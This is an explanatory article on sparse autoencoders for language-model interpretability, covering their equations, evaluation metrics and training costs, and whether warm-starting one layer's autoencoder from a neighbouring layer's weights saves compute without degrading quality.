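# Warm-starting sparse autoencoders from other layers and smaller widths

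## What a sparse autoencoder is and why training one per layer is expensive

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It approximates each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can often name what a direction responds to. Researchers who study language models this way usually train a separate SAE for every layer, and the compute required grows quickly. Several groups have therefore tried to reuse SAEs by starting a layer's SAE from the weights of a neighbouring layer's SAE (a warm start), training one SAE for several similar layers, or growing a wide SAE from a narrow one. Whether these methods make the resulting SAEs worse depends on what an SAE is supposed to find and how researchers can check that it has found it.

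### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is the activation that most of the SAEs discussed here take as input. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*,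 2024).

Reading a network's activations one neuron at a time mostly fails because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the geometry. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more properties than that must let some directions overlap. Reading one property then also picks up a little of any overlapping property that is present. If each property is rare, overlapping properties seldom occur together, and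 the network can tolerate the interference. The paper adds that polysemantic neurons can also arise without overlap, when perpendicular directions don't line up with the neurons. In both cases, finding a property means looking for a direction in the whole space.

### The equations

Take an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers. An SAE with $m$ hidden units, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, computes

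$$s_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, m),$$

$$(f_1, \dots, f_m) = \sigma(s_1, \dots, s_m),$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i.$$

The first two lines are the encoder. Hidden unit $i$ has $n$ encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and its score $s_i$ measures how strongly the activation matches those weights. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero, leaving the sparse list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = (f_1, \dots, f_m)$. The last line is the decoder, which multiplies each nonzero score by that unit's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, then adds the results and a fixed offset $\mathbf{c}$ to give the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Papers usually stack the encoder weights as the rows of one matrix and the decoder directions as the columns of another. A hidden unit together with its encoder weights,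 bias and decoder direction is a *latent*, and the full set of decoder directions is the *dictionary*. The number of latents $m$ is the SAE's *width*, and $m/n$ is its *expansion factor*.

Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})),$$

where the first term measures reconstruction error and $S$ penalises activity among the latents, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. With no pressure towards sparsity, a wide SAE could copy its input using every latent at once, and the directions would mean nothing.

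Three designs for enforcing sparsity are common. The oldest combines ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, with an L1 penalty equal to the sum of the latents' values. During training, the penalty pushes weak latents to zero but also shrinks strong ones. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty term. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets any score below it to zero, and penalises the number of latents that remain active.

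### Latents and features

Earlier papers often used "feature" both for an SAE's hidden units and for the properties a language model represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the hidden units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the properties, a distinction that matters for warm starts. We can list and count an SAE's latents, but we have no list of the model's features. A latent may capture a feature well, capture it badly, or correspond to no feature.

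The loss does not guarantee a match either, because it can be lower for a dictionary with far more latents than the data has underlying features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data drawn from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights.

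### How researchers score an SAE

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) divides the reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}.$$

Suppose there are only two activations, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the SAE returns $(1.8, 0)$ and $(0, 1.6)$. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which sum to 0.2. The squared distances from the average activation, $(1, 1)$, are 2 and 2, which sum to 4. The FVU is $0.2/4 = 0.05$, so the SAE leaves 5% of the variance unexplained.

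Papers do not always compute FVU with this formula. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) divides by the squared length of the activation instead of its variance, which would turn the 0.05 above into 0.025. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) defines FVU with squares in its main text but writes its training loss without them, and the version without squares would give 0.22 for the same reconstruction. FVU values are usually safe to compare within one paper, but comparing them across papers takes some care.

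A low FVU is also weak evidence that the latents match features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions and dictionaries of 3,200 latents. In one setting, two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

*L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. Reports of FVU must also give L0, because an SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately when it may use more latents per token. A TopK SAE fixes L0 in advance. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) have L0 settings from 10 to 150 and widths from about 16,000 to a million.

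The *cross-entropy score* tests what the language model can still do with the reconstruction. Researchers replace the real activation with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in the middle of the model's computation, let the remaining layers run, and measure the next-token prediction loss (the cross-entropy, CE). They then place that loss on a scale between the intact model and a model whose activation they have set to zero:

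$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zeroed}} - \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zeroed}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}.$$

If the intact model has a loss of 3, the zeroed one 13 and the one with the SAE 3.2, the score is $9.8/10 = 0.98$. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, so a score near 1 doesn't mean the reconstruction is nearly perfect. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports a score of 98.2% for a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. Yet with that SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Differences in the second decimal place of the score can therefore be large in practice. Some papers instead report the increase in loss directly.

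To compare two dictionaries with each other, researchers use *mean maximum cosine similarity* (MMCS). For each direction $\mathbf{a}_k$ in the first dictionary they find the closest direction $\mathbf{b}_l$ in the second, and then average the cosines:

$$\text{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{l}\, \cos(\mathbf{a}_k, \mathbf{b}_l).$$

Let $A$ contain $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let $B$ contain $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The first direction in $A$ has an exact match in $B$, with cosine 1, and the best match for the second has cosine 0.6, so the MMCS from $A$ to $B$ is 0.8. From $B$ to $A$, the best cosines are 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. The MMCS depends on the order of the sets, and it can be high even when a direction in one set has no close match in the other. Here, $(1, 0)$ is the best match for both directions in $B$, and no direction in $B$ is close to $(0, 1)$.

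Last, some latents stop activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as *dead* if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and Ghilardi and colleagues use the same threshold. Dead latents take up memory and compute but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by making two changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially reads from the same direction it writes to, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Since the starting weights affect how many latents survive, a test of a warm start also needs to count the dead ones.

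### What a full set costs

Ghilardi and colleagues illustrate the expense with Llama-3.1 8B at an expansion factor of 32. The width is $32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ latents. Each latent has 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights, so one SAE has

$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

weights, leaving aside about 135,000 biases. One such SAE for each of the 32 layers comes to about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model under study. The set also contains 4.2 million latents, and each needs a description before it is of much use to anyone.

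*Llama Scope* (He et al.) trained dictionaries at four positions in every layer of this model, with expansion factors of 8 and 32 at each position. That makes 256 dictionaries and, by the same arithmetic, roughly 172 billion weights.

Training has two steps. Researchers run the language model over text and save the activations at the chosen layer, then train the SAE on the saved vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early, small example of this process, a run with 5 to 50 million vectors took under an hour on a single GPU. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE in *Gemma Scope* on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Their main release has more than 400 SAEs, and the project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for activations.

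Ghilardi and colleagues turn the two steps into a simple formula. Let $A$ be the compute needed to produce the activations and $T$ the compute needed to train one SAE on them. One pass through the language model yields the activations of every layer, so $A$ appears once, and SAEs for $L$ layers cost

$$A + LT.$$

This assumes that someone stores the activations or trains all the SAEs while the model runs. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model once more to regenerate them.

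The wider the SAEs, the larger $LT$ is relative to $A$. By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes two arithmetic operations per weight per token, and training it takes six. On that estimate, running Llama-3.1 8B takes about 16 billion operations per token, while training thirty-two SAEs of 1.07 billion weights each takes about 206 billion, or about thirteen times as much. At an expansion factor of 8, the ratio drops to about three. Code that skips inactive latents would lower both ratios, but for wide dictionaries $LT$ makes up most of the total.

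Increasing the width also raises $T$, because the compute per training step grows in proportion to the number of latents $m$ and wider SAEs need more steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as $m^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. Combined with the extra compute per step, this implies that doubling the width roughly triples the compute needed to train an SAE to convergence.

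Large laboratories can afford the money and compute to train a sparse autoencoder for every layer. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the second Gemma Scope release, which covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Other groups have to choose which layers to cover. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) still describe a comprehensive suite for a large model as highly resource-intensive. They cover every layer of two smaller Qwen3 models, but only layers 0 to 8 of the 8-billion-parameter model.

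The three shortcuts reduce $A + LT$ in different ways. Starting a layer's SAE from its neighbour's weights aims to reduce the number of training tokens per SAE, which lowers $T$ for every layer after the first. $A$ changes little, because the first SAE still needs its full run of text. Training one SAE per group of layers, grouped by angular distance (the angle between two layers' activation vectors, divided by pi), replaces $L$ with the number of groups and leaves $A$ and $T$ unchanged. It is also the only one of the three that leaves fewer latents to describe. Growing a wide dictionary from a narrow one lowers $T$ because the early steps update only a fraction of the final latents. The number of SAEs stays the same, and the token budget can too. However, the early latents may become distorted, either by mixing in features that the narrow dictionary has no room for (hedging) or by failing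 to activate on cases that newer, more specific latents take over (absorption).

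## Why one layer's dictionary partly fits the next layer

The residual stream is a running total, so if $\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$ for some token, the next layer receives

$$\mathbf{x}^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{u}^{(\ell)},$$

where $\mathbf{u}^{(\ell)}$ is the combined update from attention and the MLP. The old content stays in the sum unless the update cancels it. When the update is small, the two activations are nearly the same vector, and an SAE trained on one has a fair chance of reconstructing the other.

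### How far apart neighbouring layers are

Researchers often measure the change between layers by angular distance:

$$d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}\right).$$

The distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi and colleagues averaged this distance over 10 million tokens for three models from Pythia, a family of small open language models. They report the largest distance inside each group of layers, averaged over the groups, for every possible number of groups. Distances for individual pairs of neighbours follow from those averages by subtraction, to about two decimal places:

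| Model | Neighbouring layers | Farthest two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.19–0.25 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.14–0.18 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.14–0.21 | 0.46 |

The middle column covers only neighbouring layers that the grouping procedure paired up, so some other neighbours may be farther apart. All the figures leave out the last layer. Distance grows less than proportionally with the separation between layers. In Pythia-160M, layers 3 and 4 are about 0.21 apart, and the widest gap among layers 3 to 6 is about 0.32. The farthest pairs are close to perpendicular.

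For larger models, the best-known measurements come from work on deleting layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) compared layers in seven Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They used only the last token of each text, since only its activation depends on the whole text. Their main result is about where in each model the distance across a block of a given length is smallest. Deeper layers were usually the most alike, but blocks that included the final layer were at or near the maximum distance. The Qwen models were an exception, with some groups of very similar early layers.

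Small models may follow a different pattern. In Pythia-160M the closest neighbours are the shallow layers 0 and 1, whereas in Pythia-1B they are layers 11 and 12. Gromov and colleagues also mention an earlier study of BERT, a different type of model with a few hundred million parameters, that found the shallow layers more alike. This matters because most tests of SAE transfer use small models.

A small change in direction can still carry content that the model needs. After Gromov and colleagues removed up to roughly half the layers of Llama-2-70B and briefly retrained it, the model kept most of its accuracy on a broad knowledge test, but its accuracy on school maths problems fell as soon as they removed any layers.

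### From an angle to a reconstruction error

Suppose we had no SAE and could only rescale the old activation $\mathbf{x}$ to approximate the new one $\mathbf{y}$. The best scale is $a = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}/\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$, and it leaves a squared error of

$$\|\mathbf{y} - a\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{y}\|^2 \sin^2(\pi d).$$

The vectors $\mathbf{x} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{y} = (2, 0.65)$ are 18 degrees apart, which is an angular distance of 0.1. Scaling $\mathbf{x}$ by 2 brings it as close as possible to $\mathbf{y}$ and leaves a remainder of $(0, 0.65)$. The remainder's squared length is 0.42, about 10% of the 4.42 for $\mathbf{y}$. At a distance of 0.2, the angle is 36 degrees and the remainder is about 35% of the squared length. For the neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M in the table, it would be roughly 32% to 50%.

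An SAE's error can be lower or higher than this. It can be lower because the SAE receives the new activation as its input and can reconstruct it from thousands of directions. If its dictionary contains the direction $(0, 1)$, it can reconstruct $\mathbf{y}$ exactly, even though $\mathbf{x}$ had no component in that direction.

The reconstruction error can be higher than angular distance suggests because an SAE is sensitive to length as well as direction. For example, an SAE with a single latent that computes $f = 2x_1 - 1$ and writes along $(1, 0)$ reconstructs $(1, 0)$ perfectly. Given $(2, 0)$, which is at angular distance zero from $(1, 0)$, it returns $(3, 0)$, and the squared error is 25% of the input's squared length. *FinerCut* (2024), a paper on layer pruning, lists insensitivity to length as a drawback of angular distance.

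A large shared average can also make two layers look more alike than they are. Suppose a token's activation is $(10, 1)$ at one layer and $(10, -1)$ at the next, and the average over all tokens is $(10, 0)$ at both. The angular distance between the two activations is only 0.06, but after subtracting the average, they point in opposite directions. This matters because FVU measures error relative to the variation around the average. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) subtracted each layer's average before comparing neighbouring layers in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Neighbouring activations were still relatively similar, and more so in the larger models.

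### Applying an SAE to another layer without retraining

Angles don't settle the question, but running an SAE on a layer other than its own tests it directly. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens with an expansion factor of 8, or 6,144 latents. They then used every SAE to reconstruct every layer's activations, with no further training, and computed the cross-entropy score for all 144 combinations.

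The SAEs partly transferred to neighbouring layers. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi et al.) adds that reconstruction gets worse on more distant layers and that the decline correlates with angular distance.

An SAE also usually did better on the layer before its own than on the layer after it. This may be because each layer adds an update to the activations it receives. The SAE for layer 6 has trained on activations that still contain most of layer 5's content, but not on the update that layer 7 adds. The comparison is a little rough because zeroing different layers damages the model by different amounts, so scores at different layers are not on quite the same scale.

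The SAEs for layers 5 and 6 each scored nearly as well on the other layer as that layer's own SAE did. The two layers are about 0.2 apart, a distance at which rescaling alone would leave 35% of the squared length. The cross-entropy score is a loose test, though, and a near tie on it does not show that the same latents were active or that they meant the same thing. Ghilardi and colleagues, who tested one small model at one width, call the transfer partial and say it may not be reliable enough for downstream use.

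### What spoils the fit

Some of the mismatch comes from scale. Lawson and colleagues found that the average length of residual stream activations grows with depth in the Pythia models. Longer activations produce larger scores in the encoder, but the biases and thresholds are still set for the old layer. With a threshold of 1 and no bias, a score of 0.95 leaves a latent off. If the next layer's activations are 10% longer, an activation pointing in the same direction scores 1.045 and turns the latent on.

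Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found in *Mechanistic Permutability* that the average JumpReLU threshold rises with activation length in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A TopK SAE is less sensitive to changes in activation scale, because multiplying every score by the same number does not change which scores are largest, but its biases can still be wrong for the new scale. Scaling activations to a standard size before encoding removes most of the difficulty for either design.

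A change in the average activation between layers causes a separate error. An SAE's fixed offset $\mathbf{c}$ is fitted to the layer it was trained on. If the next layer's average activation differs by a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the reconstruction is off by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ on every token unless some latents compensate. The shift also changes the score of latent $i$ by $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$ on every token, which can switch the latent on or off regardless of the text. Subtracting the new layer's average and adding back the old one would correct this without training.

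A feature's direction can also rotate between layers. If it rotates by 30 degrees from layer 5 to layer 6, the layer 5 decoder direction can recover at most 75% of the feature's squared length at layer 6. A linear map between the layers could undo a rotation that all features share. Lawson and colleagues tried something close to this with the *tuned lens*, a set of maps that translate each layer's activations towards the final layer's. They trained one SAE on all layers and found that, for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer. Applying the tuned lens first did not obviously change that, but its maps are trained to predict the model's output, so they may not be the best maps for aligning features.

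New features are harder to handle because no rescaling, shift or rotation can supply them. When a layer's attention or MLP writes a property that was not already in the residual stream, the old dictionary may have no direction for it. The SAE then leaves the property in the reconstruction error or approximates it with unrelated latents.

The last layer is a special case because the model turns its output into next-token predictions. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi and colleagues report that its reconstruction errors consistently follow a different pattern, and they give it its own SAE. Gromov and colleagues measured large distances for blocks ending at the final layer, which also suggests that this layer differs from the others.

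The 144 scores from Pythia-160M do not separate these causes. A low score could mean that the neighbouring layer has different features, or only that its activations have larger norms.

### Matching latents across layers

Another way to see how much two layers share is to train an SAE on each separately and look for latents that correspond. Balagansky and colleagues did this with SAE Match, which pairs the latents at two layers one-to-one so as to minimise the total squared difference between the paired latents' weights.

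Folding each latent's threshold $\theta_i$ into its weights before the comparison is meant to keep differences in scale from distorting it. Folding divides the latent's encoder weights and bias by $\theta_i$, multiplies its decoder direction by $\theta_i$ and sets the threshold to 1. The SAE's output stays the same, but the lengths of the decoder directions then reflect the typical size of activations at their layer. Folding improved the matches.

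How well latents persisted across layers depended heavily on depth. A language model compared written descriptions of the matched latents and labelled each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. In the first layers of Gemma 2 2B, almost no pairs were labelled the same, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers.

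The poor result in early layers is partly an artefact of the SAEs. Those for layers 2, 3 and 4 had L0 values of 141, 59 and 125, while those for layers 5 to 24 stayed between 68 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar L0, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations considerably better. Two SAEs that use very different numbers of latents per token will divide up the same activation differently, even if the model's features haven't changed. One-to-one matching also pairs every latent, including those with no real counterpart. Between layers 19 and 20, the pairs with the largest weight differences had no evident similarity in meaning.

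They also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded an activation at one layer, moved each latent's value to its match at the next layer, and decoded it with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's loss only slightly. But decoding with the original dictionary and passing the result on worked just as well, and worked better in a closer test on layers 20 and 21. The small increase in loss is good evidence that neighbouring activations are similar, but weaker evidence that individual latents correspond.

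Matching SAE features between layers 19 and 20 by decoder directions alone worked about as well as matching by all the weights, while matching by encoder weights alone worked poorly. This matters for warm starts because similarities between two layers' SAEs are easier to see in their decoder directions than in their encoder weights.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) drops the one-to-one rule and traces each latent's origin. For each latent in a layer's residual stream SAE, it finds the closest decoder direction, by cosine similarity, in each of three other SAEs, which are trained on the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and the current layer's attention output. A close match only in the previous residual stream suggests that the model carried the feature over. Matches in both the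 previous stream and the MLP or attention output suggest that the layer processed an existing feature, and a match only in the MLP or attention output suggests a new one. Some latents have no close match in any of the three SAEs.

They checked these categories in Gemma 2 2B by recording which of the matched latents were active on the same token. Up to about layer 5 the origins were uncertain, and from layers 6 to 15 the mix of categories was fairly stable. From layer 16 the share of features carried over from the previous layer began to rise, and after layer 18 fewer new features appeared. They also removed matched latents from the activation to see whether the later latent switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed a random one of the five closest, so the cosine match captures part of the model's computation.

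Both studies suggest that a dictionary taken from another layer should need less adjustment in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, except the last, than in the early ones. Neither study supports a single persistence rate for the whole model.

Even where latents persist, each one tends to link to many latents at the next layer. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the encoder weights of every latent at the next layer to calculate how strongly it would excite each one. Across eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, the five strongest links accounted for only 20% to 24% of a latent's total link strength. An even spread over the 12,288 latents of a GPT-2 Small SAE would put about 0.04% in any five, so the links are far from random but also far from one-to-one. The calculation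 ignores biases and counts links to latents that may never be active on the same token, so these percentages don't measure the share of features that survive.

Forcing latents to align across layers did not help. When Kaneko and colleagues trained a single encoder for all layers with a separate decoder for each, the five strongest links held an even smaller share, 17% to 21% in the three GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M. They also trained latents to predict those of the next layer and followed some through GPT-2 Large. One that responded to praise, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. Another, for reported speech, split into separate latents for what someone said and who said it. A third, for local syntax, gradually lost its successor.

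When SAEs are trained separately on two layers, a latent in the first may have no match in the second because the model has dropped the feature, or because the second SAE has split it among several latents. Matching two SAEs trained separately on the same layer would show how much of the mismatch comes from training alone. A warm start makes the comparison easier because each latent keeps its index, so researchers can follow it from the old layer to the new one.

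## Starting one layer's autoencoder from its neighbour's weights

If neighbouring layers share much of their content, a trained SAE for one layer may be a better starting point for the next layer's SAE than random weights. Ghilardi and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers. They had also run every layer's SAE on every other layer of this model without retraining. In *forward transfer*, a layer's SAE starts from the weights of the previous layer's SAE, and in *backward transfer*, from those of the following layer's SAE.

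### The procedure

The recipe has three steps:

1. Train an SAE from random weights on every second layer. With layers numbered 0 to 11, forward transfer needs trained SAEs for the even layers and backward transfer for the odd ones.
2. Copy all the weights of each trained SAE into a new SAE for the neighbouring layer.
3. Train the copy on the neighbouring layer's activations, and stop when the loss reaches a chosen value or the budget runs out.

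The experiment covered more than this recipe needs. Ghilardi and colleagues already had a from-scratch SAE for every layer, and they made every possible one-step copy, 11 forward and 11 backward, so each copy can be compared with a from-scratch SAE on the same layer.

The SAEs used JumpReLU, had an expansion factor of 8, and read the residual stream after each layer's MLP. Those trained from scratch saw a billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, at a learning rate of 0.00003. The copies trained for up to 500 million tokens at a third of that rate, with a checkpoint every 100 million. A lower rate keeps early updates to the copied weights small, but it also makes it harder for a latent to move away from what it represented at the old layer.

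The learning rate fell only during the last 20% of each run, which began after 400 million tokens for the copies. The 100-million-token results therefore come from partway through a longer run. A run that ended at 100 million tokens, with its own decay, might have scored better.

### Reconstruction by layer

To measure what fine-tuning added, Ghilardi and colleagues placed each copy on a scale between two reference points: the neighbour's SAE with no retraining, and the layer's own from-scratch SAE. Writing $s$ for the cross-entropy score, the normalized score is

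$$\frac{s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{unadapted}}}{s_{\text{scratch}} - s_{\text{unadapted}}} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{unadapted}} - \text{CE}_{\text{tuned}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{unadapted}} - \text{CE}_{\text{scratch}}}.$$

The right-hand side follows because all three scores share the same zeroed and intact losses, which cancel. The normalized score is the share of the loss gap between the untuned copy and the from-scratch SAE that fine-tuning closed. A score of 0 means fine-tuning achieved nothing, 1 means the copy matched the from-scratch SAE, and above 1 means it did better. Because the zeroed loss cancels, it can't inflate this score as it does the ordinary cross-entropy score.

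| Layer | Forward, 100M tokens | Forward, 500M | Backward, 100M | Backward, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.005 | 1.052 | 1.098 |
| 4 | 0.920 | 0.946 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.439 | 0.488 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| 7 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 1.044 | 1.056 |
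| 8 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| 9 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 1.005 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| 11 | 1.003 | 1.006 | – | – |

After 100 million tokens, 16 of the 22 copies had closed at least 90% of the gap. The next 400 million tokens added little, raising the forward average from 0.89 to 0.92 and the backward average from 0.89 to 0.91. The backward copies at layers 8 and 9 got slightly worse.

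Ghilardi and colleagues describe the copies as comparable or superior to SAEs trained from scratch. On this measure, "comparable" is more accurate, since only 4 of the 22 copies finished above 1.

The SAEs for layers 5 and 6 were nearly interchangeable on the cross-entropy score even without retraining, so fine-tuning had little to improve. The two lowest scores, for forward transfer to layer 6 and backward transfer to layer 5, therefore don't mean that transfer failed. Suppose the model's loss is 3.20 with the from-scratch SAE, 3.22 with the unadapted neighbour and 3.21 with the fine-tuned copy. The normalized score is only 0.5, although the copy's loss is within 0.01 of the from-scratch SAE's. At another layer the three losses might be 3.20, 3.60 and 3.24. That copy scores 0.9, although its shortfall is four times as large.

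So a high normalized score doesn't guarantee a small absolute loss, and we can't use the table to rank layers by how well transfer worked. The scores just above 0.8 for backward transfer to layers 4 and 6 are harder to interpret, because Ghilardi and colleagues report a near tie only between layers 5 and 6.

Ghilardi and colleagues did not match L0 between runs either, though they tracked it. The sparsity penalty had the same weight throughout, but a copy could still end up with a different number of active latents from the SAE it was compared with. Some of the differences in reconstruction may therefore reflect how many latents each SAE used.

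### Forward or backward

Averaged over layers, backward transfer gave the better cross-entropy score and the lower reconstruction error at every checkpoint. That fits the earlier finding that an SAE usually does better on the layer before its own than on the layer after.

The averages cover different layers, though. Forward transfer cannot produce an SAE for layer 0, backward transfer cannot produce one for layer 11, and the from-scratch average includes both. Activation norms in the Pythia models grow with depth, which tends to raise the squared error, so leaving out layer 11 probably makes backward transfer look better than it should. Averaging over only layers 1 to 10 would remove the problem.

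Because the two directions start from different unadapted SAEs, their normalized scores show which is better only where one finishes above 1 and the other below. At 500 million tokens, this happens at layer 7, where backward transfer is better.

On another measure the order was reversed. *Direct logit attribution* estimates how much each latent pushes the model towards a correct next token and away from a wrong one, such as "3" rather than "2" after "The square root of 9 is". For latent $i$ it is

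$$f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g},$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, with respect to the activation, of the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens. Ghilardi and colleagues averaged this over latents on 64 handwritten prompts. Forward copies scored above the from-scratch SAEs at every checkpoint, and backward copies scored below them.

It's not clear that higher is better here. Adding up the attributions of all latents gives

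$$\sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g} = (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot \mathbf{g},$$

which depends on the reconstruction and the offset but not on how the SAE divides the activation into latents. If the published average keeps the signs and covers all latents, it is this sum divided by the width. A good SAE should match the value that the real activation would give, and overshooting would be an error too. The two averages also cover different layers again, and layer 11, whose output goes most directly to the prediction, counts only towards the forward one. The attribution result is a weak reason to prefer forward transfer.

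### How much training it saves

Let a from-scratch SAE take $N$ tokens and a copy take $fN$. Training all $L$ layers from scratch takes $LN$ tokens. If half the layers use copies, the total is

$$\frac{L}{2}N + \frac{L}{2}fN,$$

and the fraction saved is

$$1 - \frac{1+f}{2} = \frac{1-f}{2}.$$

Fully training 12 layers on a billion tokens each takes 12 billion tokens. Fine-tuning half of the layers on 10% of the tokens instead reduces the total to 6.6 billion, a saving of 45%. At 50%, the total is 9 billion, a saving of 25%. The paper's appendix gives the same two percentages but prints the second calculation as 9B/12B, which is 75%. The numerator should be the 3 billion tokens saved. This schedule can't save more than half the tokens, because half the layers still need full training.

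These savings are in SAE training tokens, not in total compute. By the same rule of thumb as for Llama-3.1 8B, running Pythia-160M takes about 170 million operations per token, and training its twelve SAEs takes about 680 million. The warm start reduces only the SAE training compute. Assuming that the copies reuse stored activations, a 45% reduction in tokens reduces total compute by about 36%, and a 25% reduction in tokens reduces it by 20%. With wider dictionaries, the percentage savings in tokens and compute are closer.

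A chain would save more. Train only layer 0 from scratch, fine-tune its SAE for layer 1, fine-tune that one for layer 2, and so on. The total is $N + (L-1)fN$, so the saving is

$$\frac{(L-1)(1-f)}{L}.$$

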